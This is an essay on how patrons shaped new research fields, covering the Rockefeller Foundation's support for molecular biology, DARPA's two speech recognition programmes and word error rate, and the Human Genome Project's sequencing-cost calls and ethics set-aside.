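Kohler presents Weaver as a successful "manager of science", who set priorities for an area of research without running a laboratory. His best evidence is the list of people who won grants in biochemistry and biophysics, few of whom were conventional biochemists. Most were chemists, physicists, physiologists and other outsiders. By the late 1930s the programme had helped to produce a new generation of biochemists who could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge.

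Weaver was more cautious, judging in 1936 that a considerable part of his grants had increased the amount of research without changing its nature. He thought the programme's main success was work that would not otherwise have happened, such as Pauling's and Astbury's, but he called that success "as yet potentially rather than actually" achieved. In 1958 he called every research grant "an experiment without a control". Kohler also accepts that the idea was not new. Many geneticists and embryologists were already calling for chemical explanations, so Weaver was funding an existing movement.

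The historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the favourable view in 1982. According to *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011), Abir-Am holds that the foundation sped up biology's turn to molecular explanations but had no direct part in the emergence of molecular biology as a discipline in the 1960s. Abir-Am also called the programme a "colonisation" of biology by physics and argued that its preference for physical techniques shut out other approaches.

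Whether the first claim holds arguably depends on when the field began. García Deister supports Abir-Am with the example of the operon, a model from the early 1960s of how bacteria switch genes on and off. By then the foundation had withdrawn from much of this research. But Kay (1993), in *The Molecular Vision of Life*, starts the story in 1930 and ends it with the structure of DNA in the 1950s, which puts Weaver's programme in the middle. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* describes an intermediate view, common among historians, that foundations were vital to "setting the stage" for the later field.

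The discovery of the structure of DNA provides another reply. James Watson and Francis Crick relied on X-ray data from King's College London and on ideas about helical molecules that Weaver traced through Pauling back to Astbury. The foundation had supported Pauling, Astbury and a group at King's. This fits Abir-Am's concession that the money sped things up, but it does not prove much more, because Rockefeller had so many grantees that some were likely to have contributed to almost any major discovery. *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a short history from the American science policy centre CSPO, names Rockefeller and Carnegie as the largest supporters of US health research before the war.

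Weaver's accounts bear on the charge that the programme shut out other approaches. He put spending on experimental biology from 1932 to the end of 1958 at $48.9 million, nearly half of it basic support. About $11.1 million went to branches of biology such as genetics, physiology and embryology, $10.7 million to work between biology and chemistry, and only $3.3 million to work between biology and physics. In 1938 the foundation declined to build up biophysics because that would have meant endowing professorships and laboratories.

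Weaver supported some biologists with quite different interests. Frank Lillie led biology at the University of Chicago, which received $50,000 from the foundation in 1933 for work ranging from sex hormones to the effects of crowding on animals. Kay's *Molecules, Cells, and Life*, a survey of the field's archives, mentions Lillie's research on fertilisation as one of several competing programmes in general physiology.

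These figures are evidence against a complete exclusion, but Weaver admitted to a bias. He wrote that his training almost surely made him too enthusiastic about research that yielded precise measurements, and that he found it "hard to be very excited" about systematics, the classification of species. His totals may understate the bias because they omit the proposals he turned down and because a grant listed under genetics could still favour chemical methods. Abir-Am's argument that the foundation harmed the field's rivals is consistent with her argument that it did not create the field, since a refusal can be enough to end a small line of research even though money alone cannot produce a discovery.

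Kay agrees with Kohler that the foundation had great influence but takes a darker view of that influence. In Kay's account, leading scientists and their sponsors steered biology towards their shared vision of a society in which science would help to control human behaviour. The foundation's own words support this reading, as do its early grants. In 1933 it asked whether genetics could "breed in the future superior men" and whether scientists could "rationalize human behavior". In 1934 the new programme's largest award to a single body was $80,000, to a national committee on research into sex.

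Later grants fit the theory less well. In 1937 Fosdick moved hormones, nutrition and sex research to the foundation's medical division, and Weaver, rather relieved, turned towards organic chemistry. The foundation still had social aims after the transfer, however, because its medical division continued to pay for psychiatry. The language of social benefit may have been partly salesmanship, since Weaver was addressing trustees during the Depression, and one of them wanted to spend much of the budget on studying crime. Kay's evidence is stronger on why the foundation's leaders wanted a new biology than on what Astbury or Svedberg did with the money.

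### When government money arrived

After the Second World War, NIH, the National Science Foundation, the Atomic Energy Commission and the armed services began to pay for biology on a large scale. From about 1951 the Rockefeller Foundation cut its support for biological research in the United States. It made large final grants to about half a dozen groups, and gave some outstanding scientists flexible grants lasting five or seven years. The Rockefeller Archive Center credits Weaver with designing the withdrawal and urging a move into agriculture. CSPO says that federal money had displaced the foundation's against Weaver's "advice and fervent desire".

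Molecular biology succeeded when judged by the five signs of maturity. It had several independent funders by the 1950s. Shared venues and standards came much earlier, and the foundation helped pay for them. It supported the summer symposia at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, which began in 1933 and brought specialists together for five weeks. It also paid for shared collections of fruit flies and maize for geneticists, and for a common register of names and symbols for maize genes.

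Jobs were slower to appear. In 1938 Weaver observed that able young physicists hesitated to enter biophysics because they had little chance of a permanent post. Many of the people his programme trained made their careers in biochemistry, an established discipline. Plant breeders later became important users of the field's results. In 1984 the foundation returned to molecular biology with a rice programme that helped researchers develop blight-resistant plants.

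The field also outlived its first funder's support, but this was easy because government money had arrived before the foundation left. Molecular biologists as a group never had to manage without a major funder. The Archive Center argues that the field's rapid progress attracted the new funders. That may be partly true, but research budgets were growing across American science after the war, so biology would probably have received more money anyway.

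The new patrons, federal agencies, had far more money to distribute and relied on peer review, which, as Kohler points out, left their officials with less power than Weaver had to decide whom to fund.

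## DARPA and speech recognition

At DARPA, unlike other federal agencies, programme managers could still pick a problem and choose who worked on it, much as Weaver had. They did this twice for speech recognition, the conversion of speech into text or commands by machine. From 1971 to 1976 the agency paid several laboratories to build systems that would meet a published list of numerical targets. One system met them, but DARPA ended the programme anyway. In 1986 it started a second programme, in which every group worked with the same recordings and a neutral body scored the results. Statistical methods came to dominate the field under this arrangement. They had also appeared in the first programme, but the winning team removed part of them from its system.

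### Pierce's attacks on translation and speech

John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, did a lot to make funders wary of language technology. He chaired ALPAC, a National Academy of Sciences committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation research. The report also recommended basic research on language using computers, as Liberman points out in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the IBM researcher who led the rival statistical work. So ALPAC was trying to redirect the field as well as cut it.

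Pierce criticized speech recognition research in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. He compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline". In his view, researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite from them.

In the letter, Pierce also made a technical argument, summarised in *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui [古井], 2015). On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent non-native speaker cannot, because listeners use what they already know to fill in much of what they hear. Pierce concluded that a general recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

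According to Furui, the letter led Bell Laboratories to stop its research for several years, until a visitor from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it. Liberman argues that Pierce's two interventions halted most American research on both translation and speech. This seems too strong for speech, since DARPA began a five-year programme within two years of the letter and IBM started a project in 1972.

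### The targets of 1971

Before funding any work, DARPA asked a study group under Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, whether a useful speech recognition system was feasible. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history that quotes the group's report, says that the first specification was for a system that could handle 10,000 words over the telephone by 1973, and that the group replied that three years was not enough and proposed an easier system in five.

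The result was the Speech Understanding Research programme. Its five main contractors were Carnegie Mellon, Bolt, Beranek & Newman (BBN), Lincoln Laboratory, System Development Corporation and SRI International, according to a DARPA officer in the proceedings of a government conference (Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977, *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application*). Four specialist contractors supported the main five.

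Carnegie Mellon's Harpy was the most successful system. The table compares it with the final targets, using figures from KubeDojo and from *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, a 1977 paper by Reddy, who headed the Carnegie Mellon group.

| | Target | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Many, all cooperative | Five |
| Setting | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
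| Vocabulary | 1,000 words, artificial grammar | 1,011 words, artificial grammar |
| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 recorded sentences |
| Semantic error | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About 28 million instructions |

Semantic error is the share of sentences that a system misunderstands badly enough to do the wrong thing. The study group chose this measure over perfect transcription because its members wanted machines that could carry out a task, such as finding a document.

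### Whether Harpy met them

Harpy met the numerical targets. Reddy had an interest in saying so, but the steering committee's summary, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), also describes Harpy as a working system and reports that it got 91% of sentences right. That is compatible with a 5% semantic error, because a sentence can contain a wrong word and still lead to the right action.

The targets without numbers are more open to argument. Five speakers is a generous reading of "many", and KubeDojo notes that later accounts disagree about whether the adjustment to each speaker was slight or substantial. Reddy's tests on spoken digits show how much the adjustment mattered. Harpy got 2% of digits wrong when tuned to the speaker, but 7% with one set of sound patterns for 20 speakers, and 11% over the telephone.

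Harpy also could recognize only sentences that its grammar allowed. This seriously limited its usefulness, but the study group had announced the restriction in advance, so it is a reason to criticize the target rather than to dispute the claim that Harpy met it.

The other systems fell short. Hearsay-II, also from Carnegie Mellon, had a semantic error of 16% with Harpy's grammar and 26% with a more complex one. Its error would probably have been higher on new sentences, because the team tested it on about 100 sentences from its training data. In his introduction, Reddy nevertheless calls the accuracy of Harpy and Hearsay-II "similar".

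KubeDojo reports that the systems from BBN and System Development Corporation also missed the targets. But BBN's system had a different and perhaps harder task than Harpy's. It answered questions about travel budgets, and its grammar covered what Wolf, who worked on it, calls a "relatively habitable subset of natural English". Because DARPA had set the same targets for contractors working on different tasks, it could tell who had passed but not whose method was better.

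### The method that lost in 1976

Harpy grew out of two earlier Carnegie Mellon systems, Hearsay-I and Dragon. Hearsay-I combined separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning. James Baker's Dragon put all this knowledge into a single network, where each path was one permitted pronunciation of a permitted sentence. The network was a Markov model, in which each step from one state to the next had a probability. Dragon searched every path at once for the one that best matched the recording.

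Across a range of tasks, Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong and Hearsay-I 69%, but Dragon was five to ten times slower. The thesis *The Harpy speech recognition system* describes the compromise, in which Harpy kept Dragon's network but dropped the transition probabilities and followed only a few of the best paths at a time.

This was a sensible trade-off, given the limit on computing and the 1976 deadline. In 1977 Reddy wrote that later systems did not use the Markov model. Yet Markov models returned in the 1980s, when computers were faster and researchers had more recordings to estimate the probabilities from. DARPA had asked for a system that could recognize a small artificial language on a slow machine, and the 1976 test identified the best method for that.

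Baker prepared his thesis, *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (1975), for DARPA and the Air Force, so DARPA had funded an early version of the approach that later prevailed.

### Why DARPA stopped

Factors other than the scores help explain why DARPA did not continue. The programme had reached the end of its planned five years, and Harpy was far from ready for military use. Processing a sentence on Carnegie Mellon's computer took 80 times as long as saying it and cost about five dollars. Reddy conceded that Harpy's design did not extend easily to vocabularies above 10,000 words, although he thought the difficulty could be overcome. While the programme could be called a success as a proof of feasibility, an official who wanted a usable product could reasonably decline to pay for more.

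In the following decade, long-range research on speech recognition seems to have lost its US funding, while simpler applications kept theirs. Participants often describe the period from about 1975 to 1986 as a funding winter with no research money at all, but the conference proceedings edited by Breaux and colleagues contradict this. In December 1977 one of the organisers, Mike Curran of the Naval Air Development Center, told the conference that more than a dozen government agencies were supporting voice work and that total funding was rising despite the end of DARPA's programme. Curran was promoting the field and may have been too optimistic, but he also admitted that money was moving from basic research to product development. This fits Liberman's description of the period, in which most groups outside IBM worked on small vocabularies of isolated words or stayed out of the field.

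### The same recordings and the same score

Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, started a new speech programme in 1986. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, argue that only a programme built around evaluation could have won funding in America at the time. Potential sponsors still believed Pierce, and Wayne needed a way to show them that the money was buying progress. The procedure, which people in the field call the common task method, went roughly as follows:

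1. DARPA chose a task, such as transcribing newspaper sentences read aloud, and the measure of success.
2. An outside organisation recorded many speakers and wrote down exactly what they said.
3. Every group received the same training recordings with their transcripts, while the organisers kept other recordings back for the test.
4. Each group built its recogniser in whatever way it liked.
5. At a fixed time the groups received the test recordings without transcripts, ran their systems and sent in the output.
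6. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, scored every entry with the same program.
7. The groups met to compare scores and explain what they had done.

Under this arrangement, a group gained little by relabelling its work, because it still had to submit transcripts, and NIST's program scored them without using the group's description.

The main score was the word error rate. The scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with the human transcript in the way that needs the fewest corrections. It then counts the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the extra words (insertions, I), and divides the total by the number of words actually spoken (N):

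Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "the ship left the port on Monday morning" and the machine returns "the ship left port on a Sunday morning".

| Spoken | the | ship | left | the | port | on | – | Monday | morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised | the | ship | left | – | port | on | a | Sunday | morning |
| Error | | | | deletion | | | insertion | substitution | |

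There are three errors in the eight words the speaker said, so the word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The missing "the" does no harm, while the wrong day could make someone miss the ship, but the two errors count equally. The first programme's semantic error measure would have ignored the missing "the" and counted the whole sentence as one failure. But somebody had to decide what each sentence meant and what the right response was, whereas a computer can calculate a word error rate in moments, as often as anyone wants.

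That speed changed how people worked. Church and Hestness recount that researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began to test themselves every hour, keeping any change that lowered the error. According to Liberman, some complained at first that the constant evaluations made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

### Error rates over time

Church and Hestness reprint a chart of thirty years of progress in speech recognition. It can't be read as one falling line, because the organisers moved to harder speech as the scores on easier speech improved. These are approximate word error rates for leading systems:

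| Speech | Date | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy's document-retrieval task, 1,011 words | 1976 | 3% |
| Read questions about ships, about 1,000 words | Early 1990s | 4% |
| Newspaper text read aloud | Mid-1990s | 7% |
| Telephone conversations | Mid-1990s | 40% |
| Telephone conversations | 2000 | 20% |
| Telephone conversations | 2016 | 6% |

Harpy's 3% error rate is lower than any from the 1990s, but Harpy was tuned to its five speakers and its grammar excluded most sentences. The last two rows are the best comparison in the table. Microsoft measured the 2016 figure itself, on the recordings from NIST's 2000 test, so the fall from 20% to 6% reflects better recognition. Professional transcribers who worked on the same recordings for Microsoft also had an error rate of about 6%.

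Church and Hestness warn against concluding that such machines are as good as people. When two human transcribers disagree, both may have a reasonable case, but computers make mistakes that no person would make, and a single percentage does not distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement.

### Did the test rebuild the field?

Liberman and Church both give Wayne's programme much of the credit for reviving speech and language research. According to Liberman, shared data let new groups enter cheaply, the common task gave people shared goals, and proof of small, steady gains kept the funding going for decades before there was a successful product. Some groups took part without DARPA funding, and by the winter 1993–94 tests these volunteers included teams from Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. As with the rejected applicants in the Swedish study, a call seems to have influenced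 people it did not fund, although the volunteers also got free data and a published score.

Church and Liberman both have first-hand knowledge of the programme and a reason to think well of it. Church was an early champion of statistical methods, and ETHW's *Mark Yoffe Liberman*, a profile on a website about the history of engineering, credits Liberman with creating the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the shared recordings. Nobody knows how speech research would have developed without Wayne.

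IBM offers a partial answer. Fred Jelinek's group there worked from 1972 without DARPA money, and treated recognition as a problem of recovering a message from a noisy channel. For each recording, the system looked for the sequence of words with the highest value of

P(words) × P(sounds | words)

The first term is how likely someone is to say those words, and the second is how likely those words would be to produce the sounds. IBM estimated both from large collections of examples rather than from rules written by linguists. It also compared rival algorithms on fixed training and test sets well before DARPA did. Liberman traces some of DARPA's later effort to Jelinek's wish in the mid-1980s to share the cost of data.

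DARPA made testing everyone on the same material a condition of funding, which IBM had no power to do. It did not invent that principle or the statistical method. In 1971, Newell's group had already called for "publicly available high quality data" against which people could judge claims about different systems, according to KubeDojo.

This probably helped the method spread. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore, a specialist in formal grammars, recalls that when he heard Jelinek speak in 1984, he was sure the statistical approach "could not possibly be useful". About five years later, Moore began meeting Jelinek often at DARPA's meetings. Church had also been skeptical at first. Liberman remembers suggesting in the late 1970s that Church add probabilities to the grammar in his MIT dissertation, and says Church replied with a joke.

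Researchers also had other reasons to turn to statistical methods. Church and Hestness mention the sudden abundance of data and frustration with problems too hard for existing methods. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, place the change in a longer series of fashions, from information theory to logic and back to the statistical outlook of the 1950s. It seems likely that statistical methods would have spread eventually, and that DARPA's test sped this up by publicly exposing the weaknesses of the alternatives.

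### What the score left out

Church (2011) recalls in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* that the statistical camp wanted only "a seat at the table" in the early 1990s. It later came to dominate most of the field. Church and Hestness say that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later. They accept that the field is better off, but complain that reviewers now reward numbers over insight, that publications need not explain why a system works, and that links with linguistics and the humanities have weakened. DARPA later invited proposals for AI systems that could explain their outputs.

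A second complaint is that systems do much better on standard tests than on the sponsors' real tasks. Church and Hestness call this "Godfrey's gap", after Jack Godfrey, who noticed it. One cause is that test recordings usually resemble the training recordings, while real users bring new topics and ways of speaking. Funders have tried to narrow the gap with tests on unfamiliar material, including languages announced by surprise.

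Some critics thought the whole approach would stall. *Speech Recognition Technology*, a critique published by the US National Academies in the 1990s, argues that small improvements would never reach human performance, and that researchers needed a revolution in their thinking and more basic research. Later scores count against the prediction that progress would stall, at least for transcription. The critique was perhaps half right about the revolution, since neural networks produced much of the improvement after 2010. But they outperformed the older methods on the same measure, word error rate, so the test had not confined the field to one technique.

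The charge of neglect can also be overstated. DARPA's tests in 1993–94 covered the understanding of spoken requests as well as transcription, and the agency extended its evaluations to translation, summarisation and text search. Some ideas that scored badly proved useful elsewhere. For example, researchers in other parts of artificial intelligence adopted Hearsay-II's design, in which independent modules share a common "blackboard". The charge is harder to answer for explanation and links with linguistics, which had no comparable score.

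### Maturity

Speech recognition easily passes four of the five tests. It had several independent funders even in 1977, and companies now provide the jobs and spend far more on it than government grants ever did. The field also has shared venues and standards. EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing, grew out of a small workshop that Church and others began in 1993. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) dates the Linguistic Data Consortium to 1992, when poor access to data was holding research back. The consortium has since supplied data to more than 3,600 organisations in over 70 countries, according to ETHW. Outsiders use the field's results whenever they dictate a message, and researchers in computer vision and machine learning have copied the common task method.

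Whether the field could survive without its first funder is harder to judge, because DARPA left and came back. After 1976 speech recognition research continued without DARPA, but mostly as applied work on small problems, with IBM as the main exception. By the 2010s the field was much less dependent on DARPA. In 2017 companies paid the full cost of an annual research workshop named after Jelinek for the first time. Companies had taken over as funders, though they tend to favour work tied to their products and leave less room for the speculative research that DARPA once funded.

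## The Human Genome Project: cheaper sequencing and a fixed share for ethics

The Human Genome Project was an international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, which ran from 1990 to 2003. In the United States, NIH and the Department of Energy paid for it. The project also led to two attempts to build up research that NIH had seldom supported. The first was in cheaper sequencing technology, for which NIH issued two targeted calls in 2004 that set target prices. The second was in the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genome research, which received a fixed share of the budget. Sequencing became more than 10,000 times cheaper, and companies now sell the machines. ELSI research became a recognised field, but in the United States it still relies heavily on its first funder.

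### The fear of displacement

In 1988 a National Academy of Sciences report proposed spending $200 million a year on the project for 15 years. That was more than double what the US government spent on all genetics in 1986, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. Critics asked what else the money could have paid for. Two of them, Hubbard and Wald, complained that the ethics programme's first list of topics left out the most relevant one, whether the project deserved so much when other priorities needed federal money. The project finished two years early and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

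NIH also set up a separate review panel for genome research, so that the new kind of proposal would not be rejected under the old standards. Schloss, in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*, quotes an official who recalled a worry that ordinary panels would see gene mapping as mere data gathering, and technology as something to develop "on a back burner".

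### What the 2004 calls asked for

In February 2004 the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that had led the project, published two requests for applications (RFAs) on the same day, *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing* and *Revolutionary Genome Sequencing Technologies*. Sequencing a mammal's genome then cost between $10 million and $50 million. The terms below come from the two RFAs.

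| | $100,000 genome | $1,000 genome |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Expected time | About 5 years | Up to 10 years |
| Money for 2004 | $8 million for 4 to 10 grants | $6 million for 3 to 10 grants |
| Money for 2005 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Longest grant | 3 years | 5 years |

At $100,000 per genome, researchers could afford to sequence hundreds or thousands of people to find genes that contribute to common diseases, according to analytica-world's *NHGRI Expands Effort to Revolutionize Sequencing Technologies*. NHGRI hoped that doctors could use sequencing in routine care once the price fell to $1,000.

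Sequencing machines in 2004 used the Sanger method, which made copies of a piece of DNA that stopped at different letters, sorted the copies by length and read a coloured dye at the end of each. NHGRI did not expect the cost of this method to fall below about $5 million a genome. For the nearer target, it pointed to a method that spreads huge numbers of DNA fragments over a surface and reads them at the same time. In each cycle, an enzyme adds one letter to each fragment and a detector records the signal. In 2004 this method could read no more than about 100 letters of each fragment. For the $1,000 target, NHGRI's example was the nanopore, a hole about as wide as a DNA molecule. A sensor would identify each letter as the strand passed through, with no need to copy the DNA. Applicants could also propose other methods.

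Applicants were less free in other respects. Their methods had to aim for no more than one error in 10,000 letters. They had to submit a timeline ending in a large demonstration at the target cost, with numerical milestones that NHGRI negotiated before making an award. Winners reported twice a year and met annually to share results. NHGRI could stop funding anyone who refused to share, though it let companies withhold commercially sensitive details for a time. Unlike DARPA's later speech programme, the calls set no common test.

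NHGRI also excluded two kinds of proposals. It would not support software for assembling sequences unless the applicant was also developing the technology to produce them, and it would reject any proposal to reach the target price by sequencing only selected parts of the genome. The second rule closed a loophole, because existing machines could soon have read just the genes very cheaply. In a later version of the $100,000 call, NHGRI also required applicants to show a clear advantage over technologies already on or near the market, a requirement much like DARPA's rule against small improvements.

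The first awards came in autumn 2004. GEN (2005), a biotechnology magazine, lists the companies 454 Life Sciences, Agencourt Bioscience, LI-COR and Microchip Biotechnologies, as well as Stephen Quake of Stanford University, among the winners for the $100,000 target. Some later grants were much more speculative. NHGRI's *New Grants Bolster Efforts to Generate Faster* describes a three-year, $2.2 million grant for sorting DNA fragments along the tip of a microscope probe. The balance also shifted towards the harder target, and Technology Networks reports a later round with nine awards for the $1,000 genome and two for the $100,000 one.

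Schloss counts 67 investigators who won grants under these calls between 2004 and 2013, of whom 35 (52%) had never held an NIH research grant. The share was 41% among winners under NIH's genome technology calls of 1988 to 1995. Some of these newcomers to NIH may already have worked in sequencing, for example at a sequencing company, so the figures don't necessarily contradict Myers's finding that calls mainly attract people who already work close to the topic. Schloss did not separate out early-career investigators or compare the winners with holders of open grants.

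### The price of a genome

NHGRI tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funded from 2001. It could not simply average the bills for human genomes, because until 2009 most of what the centres sequenced was not human. It took the cost of a megabase, a million letters of raw sequence from any organism, and calculated what a human genome would cost at that rate:

Cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

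Between October 2007 and October 2008, the cost of sequencing a megabase of DNA fell by a factor of 104, from $397.09 to $3.81. The cost of sequencing a human genome, which has about 3,000 megabases, fell by a factor of 21, from about $7.1 million to about $343,000. The genome cost fell less because the new machines produced shorter reads and needed a coverage of 30 (each letter read 30 times on average), compared with the 6 that NHGRI assumed for 2007.

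| Date | Cost per genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million |
| September 2002 | $61.4 million |
| October 2003 | $40.2 million |
| October 2004 | $18.5 million |
| October 2005 | $13.8 million |
| October 2006 | $10.5 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| October 2008 | $342,502 |
| October 2009 | $70,333 |
| October 2010 | $29,092 |
| October 2011 | $7,743 |
| October 2012 | $6,618 |
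| October 2013 | $5,096 |
| October 2014 | $5,731 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 |
| 2016 to 2019 | Mostly a little over $1,000 |
| 2020 to May 2022 | Roughly $500 to $900 |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell below $100,000 in the second half of 2009, five years after the first grants and almost exactly on schedule. The $1,000 genome came late; in January 2014, ten years after the call, the cost was still about $4,000. The official cost series ends in May 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*.

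These figures exclude the cost of developing technology, including NHGRI's own grants under the 2004 calls, as well as assembly and most data analysis. More importantly, the figures from 2008 onwards are for re-sequencing, in which a computer lines up short reads against an already assembled human genome. NHGRI had accepted re-sequencing as a useful early goal, but its ultimate goal in 2004 was technology for the harder task of assembling a genome from scratch. Wetterstrand and LoTempio concede that the $1,000 genome is "really the $1000 alignment", and that the longer reads better suited to assembly cost more.

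### Public grants and private investment

Sequencing costs were already falling before the calls. They had dropped more than 50-fold over about a decade, according to analytica-world, and fivefold between September 2001 and October 2004, too early for the new grants to have had any influence. The goal of a $1,000 genome also predated the calls. Anderson called it "much-vaunted" in *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*, published the same month as the calls, and Genome Biology (2004) quoted a representative of another organisation that had announced its own push for a $1,000 genome five months earlier.

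Private companies were also well advanced. *Cultivating DNA Sequencing Technology After the Human Genome Project* (Schloss, Gibbs and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2003 researchers and companies were working on several alternatives to the Sanger method, based on older ideas that nobody had fully developed. 454 Life Sciences launched its first machine in autumn 2005, a year after winning its NHGRI grant, so it must have done much of the work beforehand. Machines from Solexa, later part of Illumina, soon took over most of the sequencing at NHGRI's centres. The last big drop in the price of sequencing a human genome, from about $4,000 to under $1,400 in 2015, followed Illumina's release of a system that ran many instruments in parallel using largely the same chemistry.

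Schloss defends the grants by saying that the programme contributed funding to "versions of virtually all" the newer commercial sequencing technologies. That wording doesn't distinguish a grant to refine an existing machine from one without which the machine would not have existed. Neither Schloss nor Richard Gibbs is a neutral source, since Schloss ran the programme and Gibbs, according to the journalist Pincock, was at the dinner where 454 celebrated its launch.

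The grants look more important for the technologies that took longest. David Deamer and Daniel Branton thought of nanopore sequencing in 1989. NHGRI gave them a grant in 1995, they published a proof of principle in 1996, and NHGRI went on funding them and other groups for two decades. Oxford Nanopore brought the first machine to market in 2015. It had no direct NHGRI funding, but it licensed technology from many NHGRI grantees. Few private investors would wait 26 years for a product. However, Deamer and Branton's first grant came through a broad announcement for pilot projects, not a call for cheap sequencing. The 2004 calls sustained work that this broader funding had made possible.

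Public and private money are also hard to separate, because NHGRI funded the companies' customers. Its sequencing centres received about $163 million in 2004, compared with the $14 million on offer that year under the two calls. The centres bought new machines early and reported faults to the makers. A company that developed a cheaper machine could expect a large buyer, whether or not it had a grant. Cheap sequencing would probably have arrived without the 2004 calls, though perhaps a few years later and with fewer competing methods.

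### Five per cent for ethics

The ethics programme began in October 1988, when James Watson, who was to direct the project at NIH, unexpectedly announced at a press conference that part of the project's budget would go to studying its effects on society. Boyer and McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, leave open whether he was worried about harm or wanted to protect the project from its opponents. There was reason to worry, since people remembered the forced sterilisations and the Holocaust, which eugenics had helped to inspire, and feared that employers and insurers would turn away people with unwelcome genes.

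NIH first reserved 3% of its genome budget for ethics research and raised the share to 5% in 1991, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). The Department of Energy set aside 3% after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a 1989 hearing for having reserved nothing. In June 1993, Congress made NIH's share compulsory through the NIH Revitalization Act, which required the genome centre that later became NHGRI to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on proposals about ethical and legal issues, including patents. Under the text of the law on govinfo, the minimum does not apply in a year when the director certifies to Congress that too few proposals meet the standards of peer review.

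A set-aside gives a field more security than a one-off RFA. Ethics research received its share every year, and the amount grew with the genome budget. By the end of fiscal year 1999, NHGRI had spent more than $58 million on ethics and the Department of Energy $18.2 million. According to *Adapt or perish?*, an article on the programme's European counterparts, NIH had suddenly become the world's largest public funder of bioethics. Some scientists resented the expense and called it welfare for bioethicists.

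### From conferences to centres

Much of the earliest work consisted of conferences and theoretical studies on topics such as discrimination, the history of eugenics and the genetic enhancement of children. By September 1991, NIH had funded 25 research grants and ten conferences. Critics found this work too speculative. Boyer and McEwen, who both directed the programme, reply that the most theoretical studies were often the most influential, and that early work on altering embryos now informs debates about gene editing.

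In 1991 the programme's staff issued an RFA on screening people for the gene variants that cause cystic fibrosis in their children. They funded seven studies and had the seven teams meet regularly as a consortium, an arrangement they went on to use repeatedly. The results went to a 1997 NIH conference, which recommended how to use the test, and two medical colleges based practice guidelines on its recommendations. A second consortium, on tests for inherited cancer risk, published its advice in the medical journal *JAMA*. The consortia also taught lawyers, philosophers and social scientists enough genetics to work with geneticists, and introduced them to each other.

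In 2004 NHGRI began to fund larger centres, whose duties included training new researchers and helping to turn findings into policy. It started with four full centres and three exploratory ones, and by 2019 it had supported more than eleven. The centres have produced hundreds of articles and books, and the whole field has produced thousands. Funders elsewhere copied the model. The European Union started a similar programme in 1994, and the Netherlands and Norway reserved between 2% and 5% of some research programmes for ethics. *From reading to writing genomes* remarks that, "like it or not", the US programme has become a template for funders who want to build ethics into science.

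### Who chose the questions

The oldest objection is that the ethicists depended on the body they were supposed to examine. The dispute peaked in 1996. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the programme's working group, resigned in protest and accused Collins of stacking the group. Collins denied stopping anyone from expressing an opinion but said the group had limited autonomy because it was not a free-standing commission. The sociologist Troy Duster, who took over temporarily, asked "What about 50:50?" and called the existing division of money between science and ethics absurd.

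A committee evaluated the programme later that year. Boyer and McEwen describe the evaluation as part of routine planning, whereas Dolan and colleagues connect it with Andrews's departure. The committee concluded that the working group's task was too broad for any single body. It proposed a narrower group to oversee research and a separate committee in the health department to work on policy. The remaining members then resigned as well.

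The best evidence against the charge of dependence is that grantees sometimes gave genome scientists advice they did not want. In 1995 a group that included ELSI investigators recommended that scientists usually get new consent from donors before reusing stored tissue. Many researchers protested that this would take time and money, but the recommendations became the basis for much of current practice. The episode gives little evidence of whether grantees could have challenged the project's size or aims, because consent for tissue is a question about how to do genetics. The veto of the anthology suggests that some subjects were more sensitive than others.

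Critics also argue that genomics determined what the ethicists studied. The programme often issued calls just ahead of NHGRI's next scientific project. In 2000, for example, it invited work on the risks of studying genetic differences between groups, shortly before the HapMap Project, an international survey of human genetic variation, began. The programme's directors still cannot say whether it should fund work on DNA in criminal investigations or immigration law. A review in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical or economic analyses and suggested that NIH's standard type of research grant might be the reason.

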